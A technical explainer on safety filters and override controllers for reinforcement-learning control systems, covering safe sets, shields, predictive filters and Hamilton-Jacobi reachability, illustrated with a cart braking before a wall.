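# Safety override controllers and precomputed safe sets for reinforcement learning

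## Failure states, safe sets and why rewards alone do not keep a learner safe

A safety override controller is a control rule that takes over from another controller when that controller's next action would bring a machine into a state from which an accident is unavoidable. It relies on a safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can still avoid an accident. Engineers usually compute this set before the machine starts to operate. The method comes from control engineering and robotics. It is also used in reinforcement learning, where the controller being overridden is a program that is still learning and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

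The state of a system is the list of variables that suffices to predict what it will do next, and the action is what the controller can set at each step. For a cart on a straight track with a wall at the end, the state consists of the distance p to the wall and the speed v at which the cart approaches it. The action is how hard the motor accelerates or brakes. A model of the dynamics gives the next state x′ as a function of the current state x, the action u and a disturbance d:

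x′ = f(x, u, d)

The disturbance d stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind, a worn motor or modelling error. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in their review *The Safety Filter*, point out that a model of this form can fit any recorded history of a system if d can range widely enough. But the range must also be small enough for the model to be useful.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns the controller, which is a rule for choosing actions called the task policy. The algorithm tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, the average over all the runs that the policy might produce. A reward that arrives t steps from now usually enters the total with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns what actions do by taking them, including those that drive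 the cart into the wall.

### Penalties for failure

Subtracting points for a crash may not stop a learner from crashing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says an agent may accept a collision penalty of 100 if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty is badly scaled, or if its estimates extrapolate poorly. The first can happen even when the learner makes no mistake. Suppose that braking late gains the cart two extra points per run but causes a crash in one run out of a hundred. The penalty then averages one point per run, so braking late still gives a higher average reward.

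A larger penalty would reverse that result. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, for systems without random disturbances, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible. The proof requires that failure always occur within some fixed maximum time after it becomes unavoidable. Raising the penalty beyond this threshold does not reduce the reward these policies earn.

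The difficulty is how large the penalty must be. In one example, a robot on a shelf has a deliberately perverse reward: it loses points while it drives along the shelf and gains points while it falls off. The penalty comes only when the robot hits the ground, so discounting shrinks it exponentially with the length of the fall. With the parameters used, a fall of one time unit needs a penalty of about 4.4, and a fall of five units needs about 295. In a second example, a satellite that earns 1 point per step for staying near its orbit needs a penalty of 111. To use the general formula, an engineer must know the longest possible time to failure and the lowest value that any safe state can have, and anyone who knew both would already know a good deal about which states are safe.

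The theorem also applies only to optimal policies. According to the same paper, it is an open question whether the theorem still holds when a neural network approximates the policy. An enormous penalty is not a reliable solution either, because heavy penalties early in training can stop a learner from exploring. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) shows this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. After some early failures, the agent moved back and forth between two squares, avoiding the water but never reaching the goal.

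### Limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning therefore treats safety as a constraint rather than as part of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process has two signals, a reward for doing the task and a cost that is positive in unsafe states. The learner must maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit. Such a limit suits quantities like battery use or wear, where a little more or less does not matter much.

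A limit on expected cost does not rule out catastrophes, because it applies to an average over starting states and runs. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching* that even the optimal policy can satisfy the limit while individual runs end in failure. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead require in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the probability of ever entering a failure state be exactly zero.

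In theory, a cost limit of zero rules out all violations, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if every one is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested this in *SB-TRPO*. They trained ten established algorithms, with the limit set to zero, and one of their own on simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. On a task in which a car-like robot must reach goals among many hazards, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of a penalty as it learns, completed 45% of its episodes without a violation. Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to keep every update within the limit, completed 82%, but its average reward was negative, so much of that safety came from not doing the task. Their own method reached 66% with a respectable reward. No algorithm came close to 100% on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because violations give all of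 the algorithms a sparse signal and finite samples give them noisy gradients. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

These figures describe policies at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues set aside the failures along the way by assuming that training takes place in simulation. A learner has to crash if it can only find out from experience how bad a crash is, and neither a penalty nor a cost limit changes that. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) reduced these failures in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* by training a task policy together with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes the unsafe ones. On two simulated tasks, a pole balanced on a cart and a walking robot, their learner performed as well as or better than established methods with at least a hundred times fewer failures during training, so on those tasks, at least,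 most of the crashes in ordinary training were not needed to learn a good policy.

### Free of failure, but doomed

The alternative is to work out in advance which states are acceptable. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the cart, these are all states with p < 0. In most applications, an engineer can write down the failure set immediately.

Forbidding only those actions whose next state lies in the failure set does not keep a learner safe, because failure can already be unavoidable from a state outside that set. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car on a bend whose steering angle does not match the curve for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may have reached a position and heading from which no steering can keep it there. Roboticists call such states "inevitable collision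 states", and they are why distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor measure of safety.

The controller needs a region in which it can keep the system. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system in the set forever. From every state in the set, the policy must pick an action whose next state is also in the set. If the model includes a disturbance, the next state must be in the set for every disturbance the model allows. This guarantee covers infinitely many future steps, but it can be checked because it reduces to a condition on a single step. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state.

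A safe set is usually easy to find. The set of all states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall is one, but a cart confined to it is useless because it can never move. Engineers want the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the system can still avoid failure for all time. This set is the union of all safe sets, so there is only one. The union is itself safe because, from any state in it, the policy for at least one of the original sets still works.

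The literature has several names for this set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) matches it to the "viability kernel" of viability theory and the "winning region" of a safety game, and calls the states outside it the "losing set". The term "safe set" is more confusing because its meaning varies. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means all the states that satisfy the constraint, including those from which failure is unavoidable. In this report, it always means a set that some controller can keep the system inside.

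### The cart and its spare distance

For the cart, pencil and paper are enough to find the maximal safe set. Let the cart accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and leave disturbances out for the moment. Under full braking from speed v it stops after v/2 seconds and travels v²/4 metres. At 4 m/s it needs 4 m, and at 8 m/s it needs 16 m. Its spare distance s is what remains after an emergency stop:

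- s = p − v²/4 when the cart approaches the wall (v > 0)
- s = p when it stands still or moves away (v ≤ 0)

While the cart approaches the wall, s changes at the rate −v(1 + a/2), where a is the acceleration toward the wall and lies between −2 and 2. Full braking makes this rate zero, so the spare distance stays constant and the cart comes to rest exactly s metres from the wall. Any other action reduces the spare distance. At 4 m/s, coasting uses up 4 m of it per second, and full acceleration at that speed uses it up at 8 m per second. No action increases it while the cart is approaching. A cart with s ≥ 0 can therefore always stop in time by braking fully, while a cart with s < 0 cannot stop before it hits the wall. The maximal safe set consists of the states in which p and s are both nonnegative. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot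 Navigation*, derives the same set for a robot with an arbitrary braking limit.

When the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, it has not yet failed, but its spare distance is −1 m. Even under full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. A monitor that checked only the cart's next position, ten times a second, would not raise an alarm until the wall was about 0.4 m away.

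A fixed margin does not help either. The set of all states with p ≥ 1 contains no failure, but it is not controlled-invariant, because it includes carts approaching too fast to stop before leaving it. Requiring p ≥ v²/2 when the cart is approaching the wall, and p ≥ 0 otherwise, does give a safe set. This set is right for a cart that never brakes harder than 1 m/s², but this cart can brake harder, so keeping it at least 8 m from the wall when it approaches at 4 m/s is needlessly restrictive.

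### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Once disturbances are included again, the designer has to choose which ones the guarantee must withstand. A worst-case guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within a stated limit, called the disturbance bound. If a slope or a gust may push the cart toward the wall with up to 0.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking is certain. The worst-case stopping distance becomes v²/3, so a cart at 4 m/s needs 5.3 m instead of 4 m, and the safe set is smaller.

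Under a probabilistic guarantee, the system avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, given an assumed distribution for the disturbance. Hsu and colleagues observe that this matches the worst-case guarantee if δ is zero and the distribution covers every disturbance within the bound. With any larger δ, failures can occur even when every assumption is correct. They consider this risk acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because many of the most important events on the road are rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss.

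The period δ covers matters as much as its size. Some methods bound the chance of failure separately at each step. If that chance is one in ten thousand and the steps are independent, a controller that acts ten times a second has about a 97% chance of failing at least once in an hour, which contains 36,000 steps. Eisele and colleagues define safety over a finite horizon for a related reason. The noise in their model has no upper limit, so a push that no action can counter may eventually arrive, and they cannot guarantee safety for all future time.

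Both kinds of guarantee hold only under stated assumptions, though critics often read them as claims of absolute safety. Hsu and colleagues relate both to the "operational design domain" of automated driving, the stated conditions of road, weather and traffic under which a vehicle must work correctly. For the cart, the conditions are a wall that does not move, accurate measurements of p and v, brakes that deliver 2 m/s², and a start inside the safe set. No controller can stop the cart in time if it starts with negative spare distance. A cart moving at 4 m/s that starts to brake 4 m from the wall is exactly on the boundary of the computed set, and if a wet floor halves the braking, it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

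## How an override controller can make any learning algorithm safe

A safe set only describes where the cart may be. To keep the cart there while an unpredictable learner drives it, engineers put a safety filter between the learner and the motor. Hsu and colleagues divide the filter into three parts. A monitor checks each action that the task policy proposes. An override controller, which many authors call the fallback or backup policy, can keep the system safe on its own. An intervention rule determines what happens to an action that fails the check.

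At every control step, the parts run through the same loop:

1. The sensors measure the state, and the task policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts which states this action could lead to by the next step, given every disturbance within the bound.
3. If all of these states lie in the safe set, the filter sends the action to the motor unchanged.
4. If any of them lies outside, the intervention rule sends a different action, which is either the override controller's or another one that passes the check.

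For the cart, the override controller is full braking, and the monitor only has to compute the spare distance that would remain after the proposed action. A careful task policy may never trigger the override controller. The filter ensures that the override controller would still work if it had to take over.

Researchers who let learning algorithms control real hardware used to protect it without an automatic override. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, mention a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that flew inside a net. Automatic overrides for online learning, in which a robot learns while it operates, date from about 2012. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety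 Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, wrapped a learning controller inside a second controller that guarded against worst-case disturbances. Their quadrotor learned in flight to control its altitude better than their own hand-tuned controller did. Failure can also mean something other than a crash, such as losing sight of a target. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in its field of view while it learned how the vehicle moved.

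### Taking over or adjusting the action

Suppose the cart is 4.5 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, which leaves 0.5 m of spare distance. The task policy proposes full acceleration for the next 0.1 s. While the cart is approaching the wall, a step at acceleration a uses up spare distance equal to (1 + a/2) times the distance travelled. Full acceleration would move the cart 0.41 m and use up 0.82 m of spare distance, which is more than the 0.5 m available, so the action fails the check.

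A switching filter now gives control to the override controller for this step, which brakes at 2 m/s². A minimal-change filter picks the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, so the cart keeps accelerating, but at a little under 0.5 m/s².

Switching can be abrupt. If the task policy keeps proposing full acceleration, the switching filter brakes fully for eight steps, until the cart has slowed to 2.4 m/s. It then lets one step of full acceleration through and brakes again. Wabersich and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated an inverted pendulum and fed its filter a signal that pushed as hard as possible, first one way and then the other. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but near the edge of the safe set the torque jumped rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering and try to avoid.

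Making the smallest change at each step can also lead to harsh corrections later. After one step at just under 0.5 m/s², the cart has no spare distance left, so the minimal-change filter must brake fully from then on. Ideally, a filter would minimise the total change over the whole run, but Wabersich and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical because it requires knowing in advance what the task policy will propose. Control barrier functions make the corrections gentler by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary.

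Finding the closest safe action also requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist in any sensible form for choices such as "turn left", "turn right" and "stop". In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call the minimal-change approach action projection. They distinguish it from action replacement, which substitutes either the override controller's action or a random safe one, and from action masking, which lets the learner choose only from safe actions. They tested all three on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor with five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average, although it is comparatively simple to build.

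A filter can also combine the two kinds of intervention. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a safe action near the proposed one, but only for a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, it applies the override controller's action. Without this fallback, the robot would have no safe command to carry out when the search failed.

### The guarantee

The argument that a filter keeps the system safe has five premises:

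Premise 1: The system starts in the safe set.

Premise 2: The override controller can keep the real system in this set, whatever disturbances occur.

Premise 3: The filter knows the state well enough to recognise actions that could take the system out of the set.

Premise 4: The filter checks each action early enough to prevent the exit.

Premise 5: Every action passes through the filter.

Conclusion: The system never enters a failure state, whatever the task policy proposes.

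Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem about safety filters. Their proof defines Ω as the set of all states from which the override controller, if it took over and stayed in control, would avoid failure forever under every disturbance within the bound. Ω contains no failure state. It is also controlled-invariant, because one step under the override controller leads to another state from which that controller avoids failure. For a cart whose override controller brakes fully, Ω is the maximal safe set. If the controller braked less hard, Ω would be smaller.

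The monitor passes an action u in state x only if f(x, u, d) lies in Ω for every disturbance d within the bound. The system starts in Ω, and induction over the control steps shows that it stays there. Suppose it is in Ω at step k. The filter applies either an action that passed the check, which leads to a state in Ω, or the override controller's action, which also keeps the system in Ω. The system is therefore in Ω at step k + 1.

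The monitor must reject every dangerous action, but the proof still holds if it raises false alarms by rejecting harmless ones, even the override controller's action. Hsu and colleagues' formal definition does not restrict the intervention rule when the override controller's action is rejected, so the induction requires the filter to use the override controller whenever no action has passed the monitor. If the filter repeated its last command instead, the system could leave Ω after a false alarm.

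This argument holds for any task policy, including an untrained neural network, a policy that changes after every step, or even one designed to steer for the wall. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, stress that the guarantee holds regardless of how quickly the learner converges. An engineer only has to analyse the override controller, and can choose one that makes this easy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, assumes a linear override controller, whose output is a weighted sum of the state variables.

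Fisac and colleagues tested this independence on a real quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Their safety analysis treated the vehicle as a simple point mass, and some runs began with a policy that contained no useful information about the task. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing.

The theorem guarantees only safety, not that the learner will learn anything. A filter that intervenes often may slow learning or change which policy is best. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues warn in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* that a learner with no information about the boundary may keep driving into it.

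The induction also depends on a worst-case guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how it can fail when the designer allows some risk. At each of four steps, an agent can take a safe action or a risky one with a 10% chance of failure. The designer wants the total risk over the four steps to be at most 10%. A filter might allow any action as long as the risk from the current state onward could still be kept within that limit. It would then allow the risky action every time, because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps has about a 34% chance of failure. A stricter filter would have to track the risks already taken, which Könighofer and colleagues say tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

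### How the premises can fail

Suppose the cart's speed sensor reads 5% low. At a true speed of 4 m/s, the filter receives 3.8 m/s and calculates a stopping distance of 3.61 m, but the cart needs 4 m. If the filter waits to brake until the cart is 3.61 m from the wall, the cart hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s, even though every calculation in the filter was correct for the state it received.

If the designer knows how large the error can be, the filter can check the worst state that fits the measurement. Hsu and colleagues describe a general version that considers all states compatible with the sensor readings so far and treats the whole set as a failure if it contains any failure state. They apply this to a robot in an unmapped but motionless environment. The robot counts space as free only after its sensors have confirmed it, and it must always be able to stop within the confirmed space.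 If the cart's sensors reached only 9 m ahead, this rule would limit it to 6 m/s. The rule works because discovering more free space never invalidates an earlier stopping plan. It would not work if obstacles could move into confirmed space, or if the sensors misread an obstacle as free space. Könighofer and colleagues likewise note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

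**A weak actuator.** Premise 2 is false on the wet floor, which halves the cart's braking. The spare distance now shrinks even under full braking, by 2 m per second at a speed of 4 m/s, so the engineer's computed set is no longer controlled-invariant. The filter detects the boundary correctly and commands full braking on time, but the cart still crashes. A larger disturbance bound would cover the weaker brakes, but choosing this bound and noticing during operation that it is wrong is a separate problem.

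No filter can save a cart that starts outside the safe set, where its spare distance is already negative. A cart can also end up outside the set in the middle of a run. If somebody puts a box 3 m in front of a cart moving at 4 m/s, the failure set changes and the cart's previously safe state becomes unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in practice, designers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others.

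The filter still needs a rule for such states. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Full braking from 3 m reduces the cart's impact speed to 2 m/s, compared with 4 m/s if it coasts and 5.3 m/s if it accelerates. A minimal-change filter may have no solution here, because no action satisfies its condition, so its designer has to specify a fallback action separately.

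**An action might bypass the filter** if a start-up routine sends commands before the filter is running, or if a program has direct access to the motor. A single unfiltered step can be enough to make the system unsafe. For example, a cart moving at 4 m/s with 0.5 m more than it needs to stop will be 0.32 m short after one unfiltered step of full acceleration.

In the continuous-time switching rule of Akametalu and colleagues, the learner may do anything in the interior of the safe set, and the override controller acts at the boundary. This is correct if the filter can react the moment the system reaches the boundary, but a digital filter that checks the cart every 0.1 s can miss that moment. In the same example, when the cart has 0.5 m more than it needs to stop, it is inside the safe set, so a filter that checks only the present state allows full acceleration. By the next check, the cart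 is 4.09 m from the wall, moving at 4.2 m/s, and needs 4.41 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at 1.1 m/s.

There are two ways to repair this. The filter can intervene earlier, as soon as the spare distance falls below the most that one step could use up. For a cart approaching at speed v, this margin is 0.2v + 0.02 m, or 0.82 m at 4 m/s and 1.62 m at 8 m/s. Alternatively, the filter can check the state that the proposed action would lead to, as in the loop described earlier. This one-step look-ahead is less restrictive. With 0.5 m to spare at 4 m/s, the margin rule forces the cart to brake, while the look-ahead would let it coast, because coasting would use up only 0.4 m.

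Both repairs assume that each step lasts 0.1 s. If one step takes 0.15 s, full acceleration at 4 m/s uses up almost 1.25 m. If the filter needs a whole step to compute its answer, the cart may use up 1.68 m before the override takes effect. The look-ahead must then start from the state the cart will have reached when the override takes effect. *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell and Kaynama, 2015) presents a method for computing safe sets that remains valid when the step length varies.

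Checking at intervals can also miss a failure between two checks. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and checks its position ten times a second travels a metre between checks, so it can find both positions clear even when a thin pole stands between them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves its guarantee for a system that holds each action constant until the next check. The guarantee extends to the time between checks only if the dynamics do not change too abruptly and the controller runs fast enough. Hsu and colleagues give the same warning about discrete-time models in general.

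### Shields on finite models

Computer scientists call a closely related device a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning to enforce rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule can simply limit the state, for example by setting a minimum water level in a tank. It can also refer to the past, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The model then needs an extra variable that records how long the valve has been open, and with that variable the rule is again a ban on certain states.

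The shield's designer models the environment as a finite set of states with transitions between them. Safety then becomes a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks the worst outcome for the agent. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid, where the wind can turn a move north into a move northeast. The algorithm starts with the collision states and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if every action available there has a possible outcome that is a collision or an already marked state. For instance, a cell beside a building is dangerous if the drone can only go north or east and the wind can turn either move into a collision. The algorithm repeats this step until it finds no more dangerous states. The unmarked states form the maximal safe set of the finite model.

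The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of this graph, but the graph grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. Leaving out everything that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination, makes the model smaller.

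A finite model of a continuous system has to group states into cells. Suppose one cell contains all carts that are 4 to 5 m from the wall and approaching it at 3 to 4 m/s. The shield must treat every cart in this cell like the one at 4 m and 4 m/s, which has no spare distance, although the cart at 5 m and 3 m/s has 2.75 m to spare. Smaller cells make the shield less overcautious but increase the number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require the model to be exact, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. If it is not conservative, Premise 2 may be false, in which case the shield's guarantee fails.

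A shield can correct the learner's actions, like the filters described above, or give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Providing a list is easy if the learning algorithm already accepts one, as versions of several common algorithms do. Shields have also become harder to distinguish from control-engineering filters. For example, *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that work directly with continuous states and actions, without a finite grid.

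### Filters that simulate the override controller

A filter can also avoid a large computation in advance by simulating each proposed action while the system is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives a simple version. The designer supplies an override controller and a small set of states from which this controller is known to keep the system safe forever, such as all states in which a robot stands still away from obstacles. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the override controller. If the simulated system reaches the small set within N steps without failing, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the override controller takes over.

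For the cart at 4.5 m and 4 m/s, the filter simulates one step of coasting and then full braking. The simulated cart stops after another 2 seconds, 0.1 m from the wall, so the filter allows coasting. If the task policy proposes full acceleration instead, the simulated cart hits the wall, so the filter brakes.

The induction is the same as before, with Ω now containing the states from which the override controller reaches the small set in time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these states "recoverable". The filter only has to check by simulation whether the next state is in Ω, so it doesn't need to compute the whole set. Simulation therefore suits systems with many state variables, for which that computation would take too long. However, the filter has to run a simulation at every step, while a filter with a precomputed set only looks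 up or evaluates a number.

The filter may reject safe actions if the simulation is too short. With a limit of 15 braking steps, the cart can never approach the wall faster than 3 m/s, even from a kilometre away, because the simulated cart would not stop before the simulation ends. A poor override controller also makes the filter too restrictive. If it brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter intervenes much earlier than necessary. Hsu and colleagues note that a simulating filter becomes exactly the least-restrictive one if it has an ideal override controller and the maximal safe set as its target. For the cart, full braking and a long enough simulation already achieve this.

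A poor override controller therefore makes the filter restrictive but not unsafe, as long as the simulation is accurate. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* takes advantage of this by training a neural network to steer the system into a small set around a resting state. Only the small set and the simple controller that holds the system there need a proof, because the filter relies on the network only where the simulation shows that it succeeds. The method kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables safe in every test. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) similarly uses a recovery policy to bring the robot close to a resting point and a linear controller to keep it there.

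*Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several override controllers in parallel. This helps when no single emergency manoeuvre suits every situation. For example, a vehicle may be able to steer around an obstacle that it can no longer stop for. The filter selects the controller that stays safe in simulation and leaves the task policy the largest range of actions. The calculations took milliseconds on average, and the method also ran on a real rover among pedestrians.

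Predictive safety filters compute a new emergency plan at every step. They search for a sequence of actions that leads to a known safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learning algorithm proposed. If the search fails, the filter continues with the rest of the previous plan, which already leads to the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that this is harder when obstacles move, because the safe set may then change over time.

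A single simulation is enough only if the model is exact. With disturbances, the filter must account for every state the system could reach. If gusts can speed up or slow down the cart by up to 0.5 m/s², an emergency stop from 4 m/s takes between 3.2 and 5.3 m, so the filter can treat the stop as safe only if the full 5.3 m is clear. For more complicated systems, the filter usually has to enclose the possible states in a larger but simpler shape, which makes it more cautious. The assumed disturbance bound must also be correct, because a gust outside it can push the cart past the farthest predicted stopping point.

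## Computing the largest safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The stopping formula gives the cart's maximal safe set directly, but most machines have no such formula. A car can steer around an obstacle as well as brake, and a drone can climb, turn or slow down while the wind pushes it. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability is the standard numerical method for finding the maximal safe set of such systems. Like the shield algorithm for finite models, it starts from the failure set and works backwards. It gives every state a number, the margin by which the system can still avoid failure, whereas the shield algorithm only marks states as safe or dangerous.

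### A game about the smallest margin

The engineer first chooses a margin function g(x), which is negative in the failure set and nonnegative elsewhere. The usual choice is the distance to the boundary of the failure set, with a negative sign inside the set. For the cart, g(x) is the distance p to the wall.

We can treat safety as a game between two players, where the score is the smallest margin that ever occurs. At every moment, one player chooses the action u to maximize the score, and the other chooses the disturbance d, within the disturbance bound, to minimize it. The safety value function V(x) is the score of a game that starts in state x when both play perfectly.

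If V(x) is 2 for the cart, some controller can keep it at least 2 m from the wall whatever disturbances occur. If V(x) is negative, no controller can guarantee that the cart avoids the wall. The maximal safe set is therefore all states with V(x) ≥ 0. The value function in ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but V depends only on the cart's smallest distance from the wall, so time spent far from the wall cannot offset a collision.

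The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Hsu and colleagues describe his distinction between a "game of kind", which one player wins, and a "game of degree", which has a continuous score. Isaacs showed that every game of kind can be recast as a game of degree. For example, the question of whether the cart crashes becomes a score for how close it comes to crashing. A controller that plays the game of degree perfectly also plays the original game perfectly.

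Wind can be treated as an opponent because a controller that withstands the worst gusts within the bound also withstands all the milder ones. In other problems the opponent is real. In a standard test called Air3D, two aircraft fly in two dimensions and one tries to hit the other. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) uses a version in which both fly at 5 m/s, turn at up to one radian per second and collide if they come within 5 m of each other. The state has three variables, two for the relative position and one for the relative heading.

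### The backward recursion

The smallest margin of a run is either the margin right now or the smallest margin of the rest of the run, whichever is lower. The rest of the run starts in the next state, f(x, u, d). This gives an equation for V:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. For each action u, the inner minimum is the lowest next-state value that any disturbance d can cause. The maximum over u is the best of these worst-case values, and the outer minimum is the smaller of that result and the current margin g(x). Because the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, the disturbance may depend on the action, which is the cautious assumption. Fisac and colleagues show that in continuous time the order of the two makes no difference if action and disturbance affect the motion separately, as they do for the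 cart, where a gust adds to the acceleration.

V stands on both sides of the equation, so the computation has to approach it step by step. For a run of zero steps, the smallest margin is g(x). Inserting g for V on the right-hand side gives the smallest margin over one step, inserting that result gives the smallest margin over two steps, and so on. Take the cart that is 3 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, with no disturbance. Its best action is always full braking, and its value changes as the computation looks further ahead:

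| Time looked ahead | Smallest distance to the wall |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.25 m |
| 1 s | 0 m |
| 1.5 s | −0.75 m |
| 2 s or more | −1 m |

The cart has stopped after two seconds, so extending the computation further doesn't change the value. The final value, −1 m, is the cart's spare distance. The computation must not end too soon, because the values start too high and then fall. If it covered only one second, it would wrongly classify this cart as safe.

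The starting point matters too, because V is not the only function that satisfies the equation. Suppose the smallest margin anywhere on the computer's map of the track is −1 m. The function that equals −1 in every state then also satisfies the equation, and under it the whole track would count as unsafe. Starting from g avoids this because the values decrease until they reach the largest function that satisfies the equation, which is V. Wabersich and colleagues warn of the same ambiguity in continuous time and recommend either a long but finite horizon or a discounted version of the problem, which has only one solution.

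### The continuous version

Physical models usually give the rate at which the state changes, ẋ = F(x, u, d), instead of the next state. The recursion then turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · F(x, u, d) }

V(x, t) is now the smallest margin between time t and the end of the horizon, T, so V(x, T) = g(x). The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, and its product with F is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes in a fixed state because less of the horizon remains. If the horizon is long enough, V no longer depends on t inside the safe set, so this term is zero there.

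The two parts of the minimum correspond to two cases. If the present margin is larger than V, the margin will be smallest at some later time. Perfect play keeps V constant until then, so the second part is zero. If the present margin equals V, the first part is zero and the margin is already at its smallest. The second part cannot be negative, because the controller can prevent the margin from shrinking further.

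For the cart, one can check a proposed solution by hand. When the cart is approaching the wall, let V = p − v²/4, which has slope 1 along p and −v/2 along v. The distance p changes at the rate −v and the speed v at the rate a, so V changes at the rate −v − (v/2)a. As shown earlier, the maximum of this rate is zero, reached under full braking, as the equation requires. When the cart is standing still or moving away, V = p, and the first part of the minimum is zero. The cart's safety value function is therefore its spare distance.

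If gusts can accelerate the cart by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, the value function for an approaching cart becomes V = p − v²/3. Its rate of change is −v − (2v/3)(a + d), which is zero when the cart brakes fully against the worst gust, with a = −2 and d = 0.5. At 4 m/s, the cart needs 5.33 m, the worst-case stopping distance found earlier.

### Filling in the grid

A computer can store V only at a finite number of points, so it divides each state variable into steps and works on the resulting grid. The basic algorithm follows the recursion directly:

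1. At every grid point x, set V(x) to the margin g(x).
2. At every grid point, try each action against each disturbance, and use the model to find the next state. This state usually lies between grid points, so estimate its value from the neighbouring ones.
3. Take the worst value for each action, then the best of these over all actions. Replace V(x) by this number or by g(x), whichever is lower.
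4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass over the grid changes no value by more than a small tolerance.
5. Store V and, for each grid point, the action that gave the best result in the last pass.

For the cart, a grid of 100 distances by 100 speeds is small, with 10,000 points. In continuous time, the best action is always full braking or full acceleration, because V changes in proportion to the acceleration, and the worst gust is likewise one of the two extremes. There are therefore four combinations to try at each point. A cart at 10 m/s needs up to 6.7 seconds to stop against the worst gusts, so the computation takes 67 passes with steps of 0.1 s, or about 2.7 million look-ups in total.

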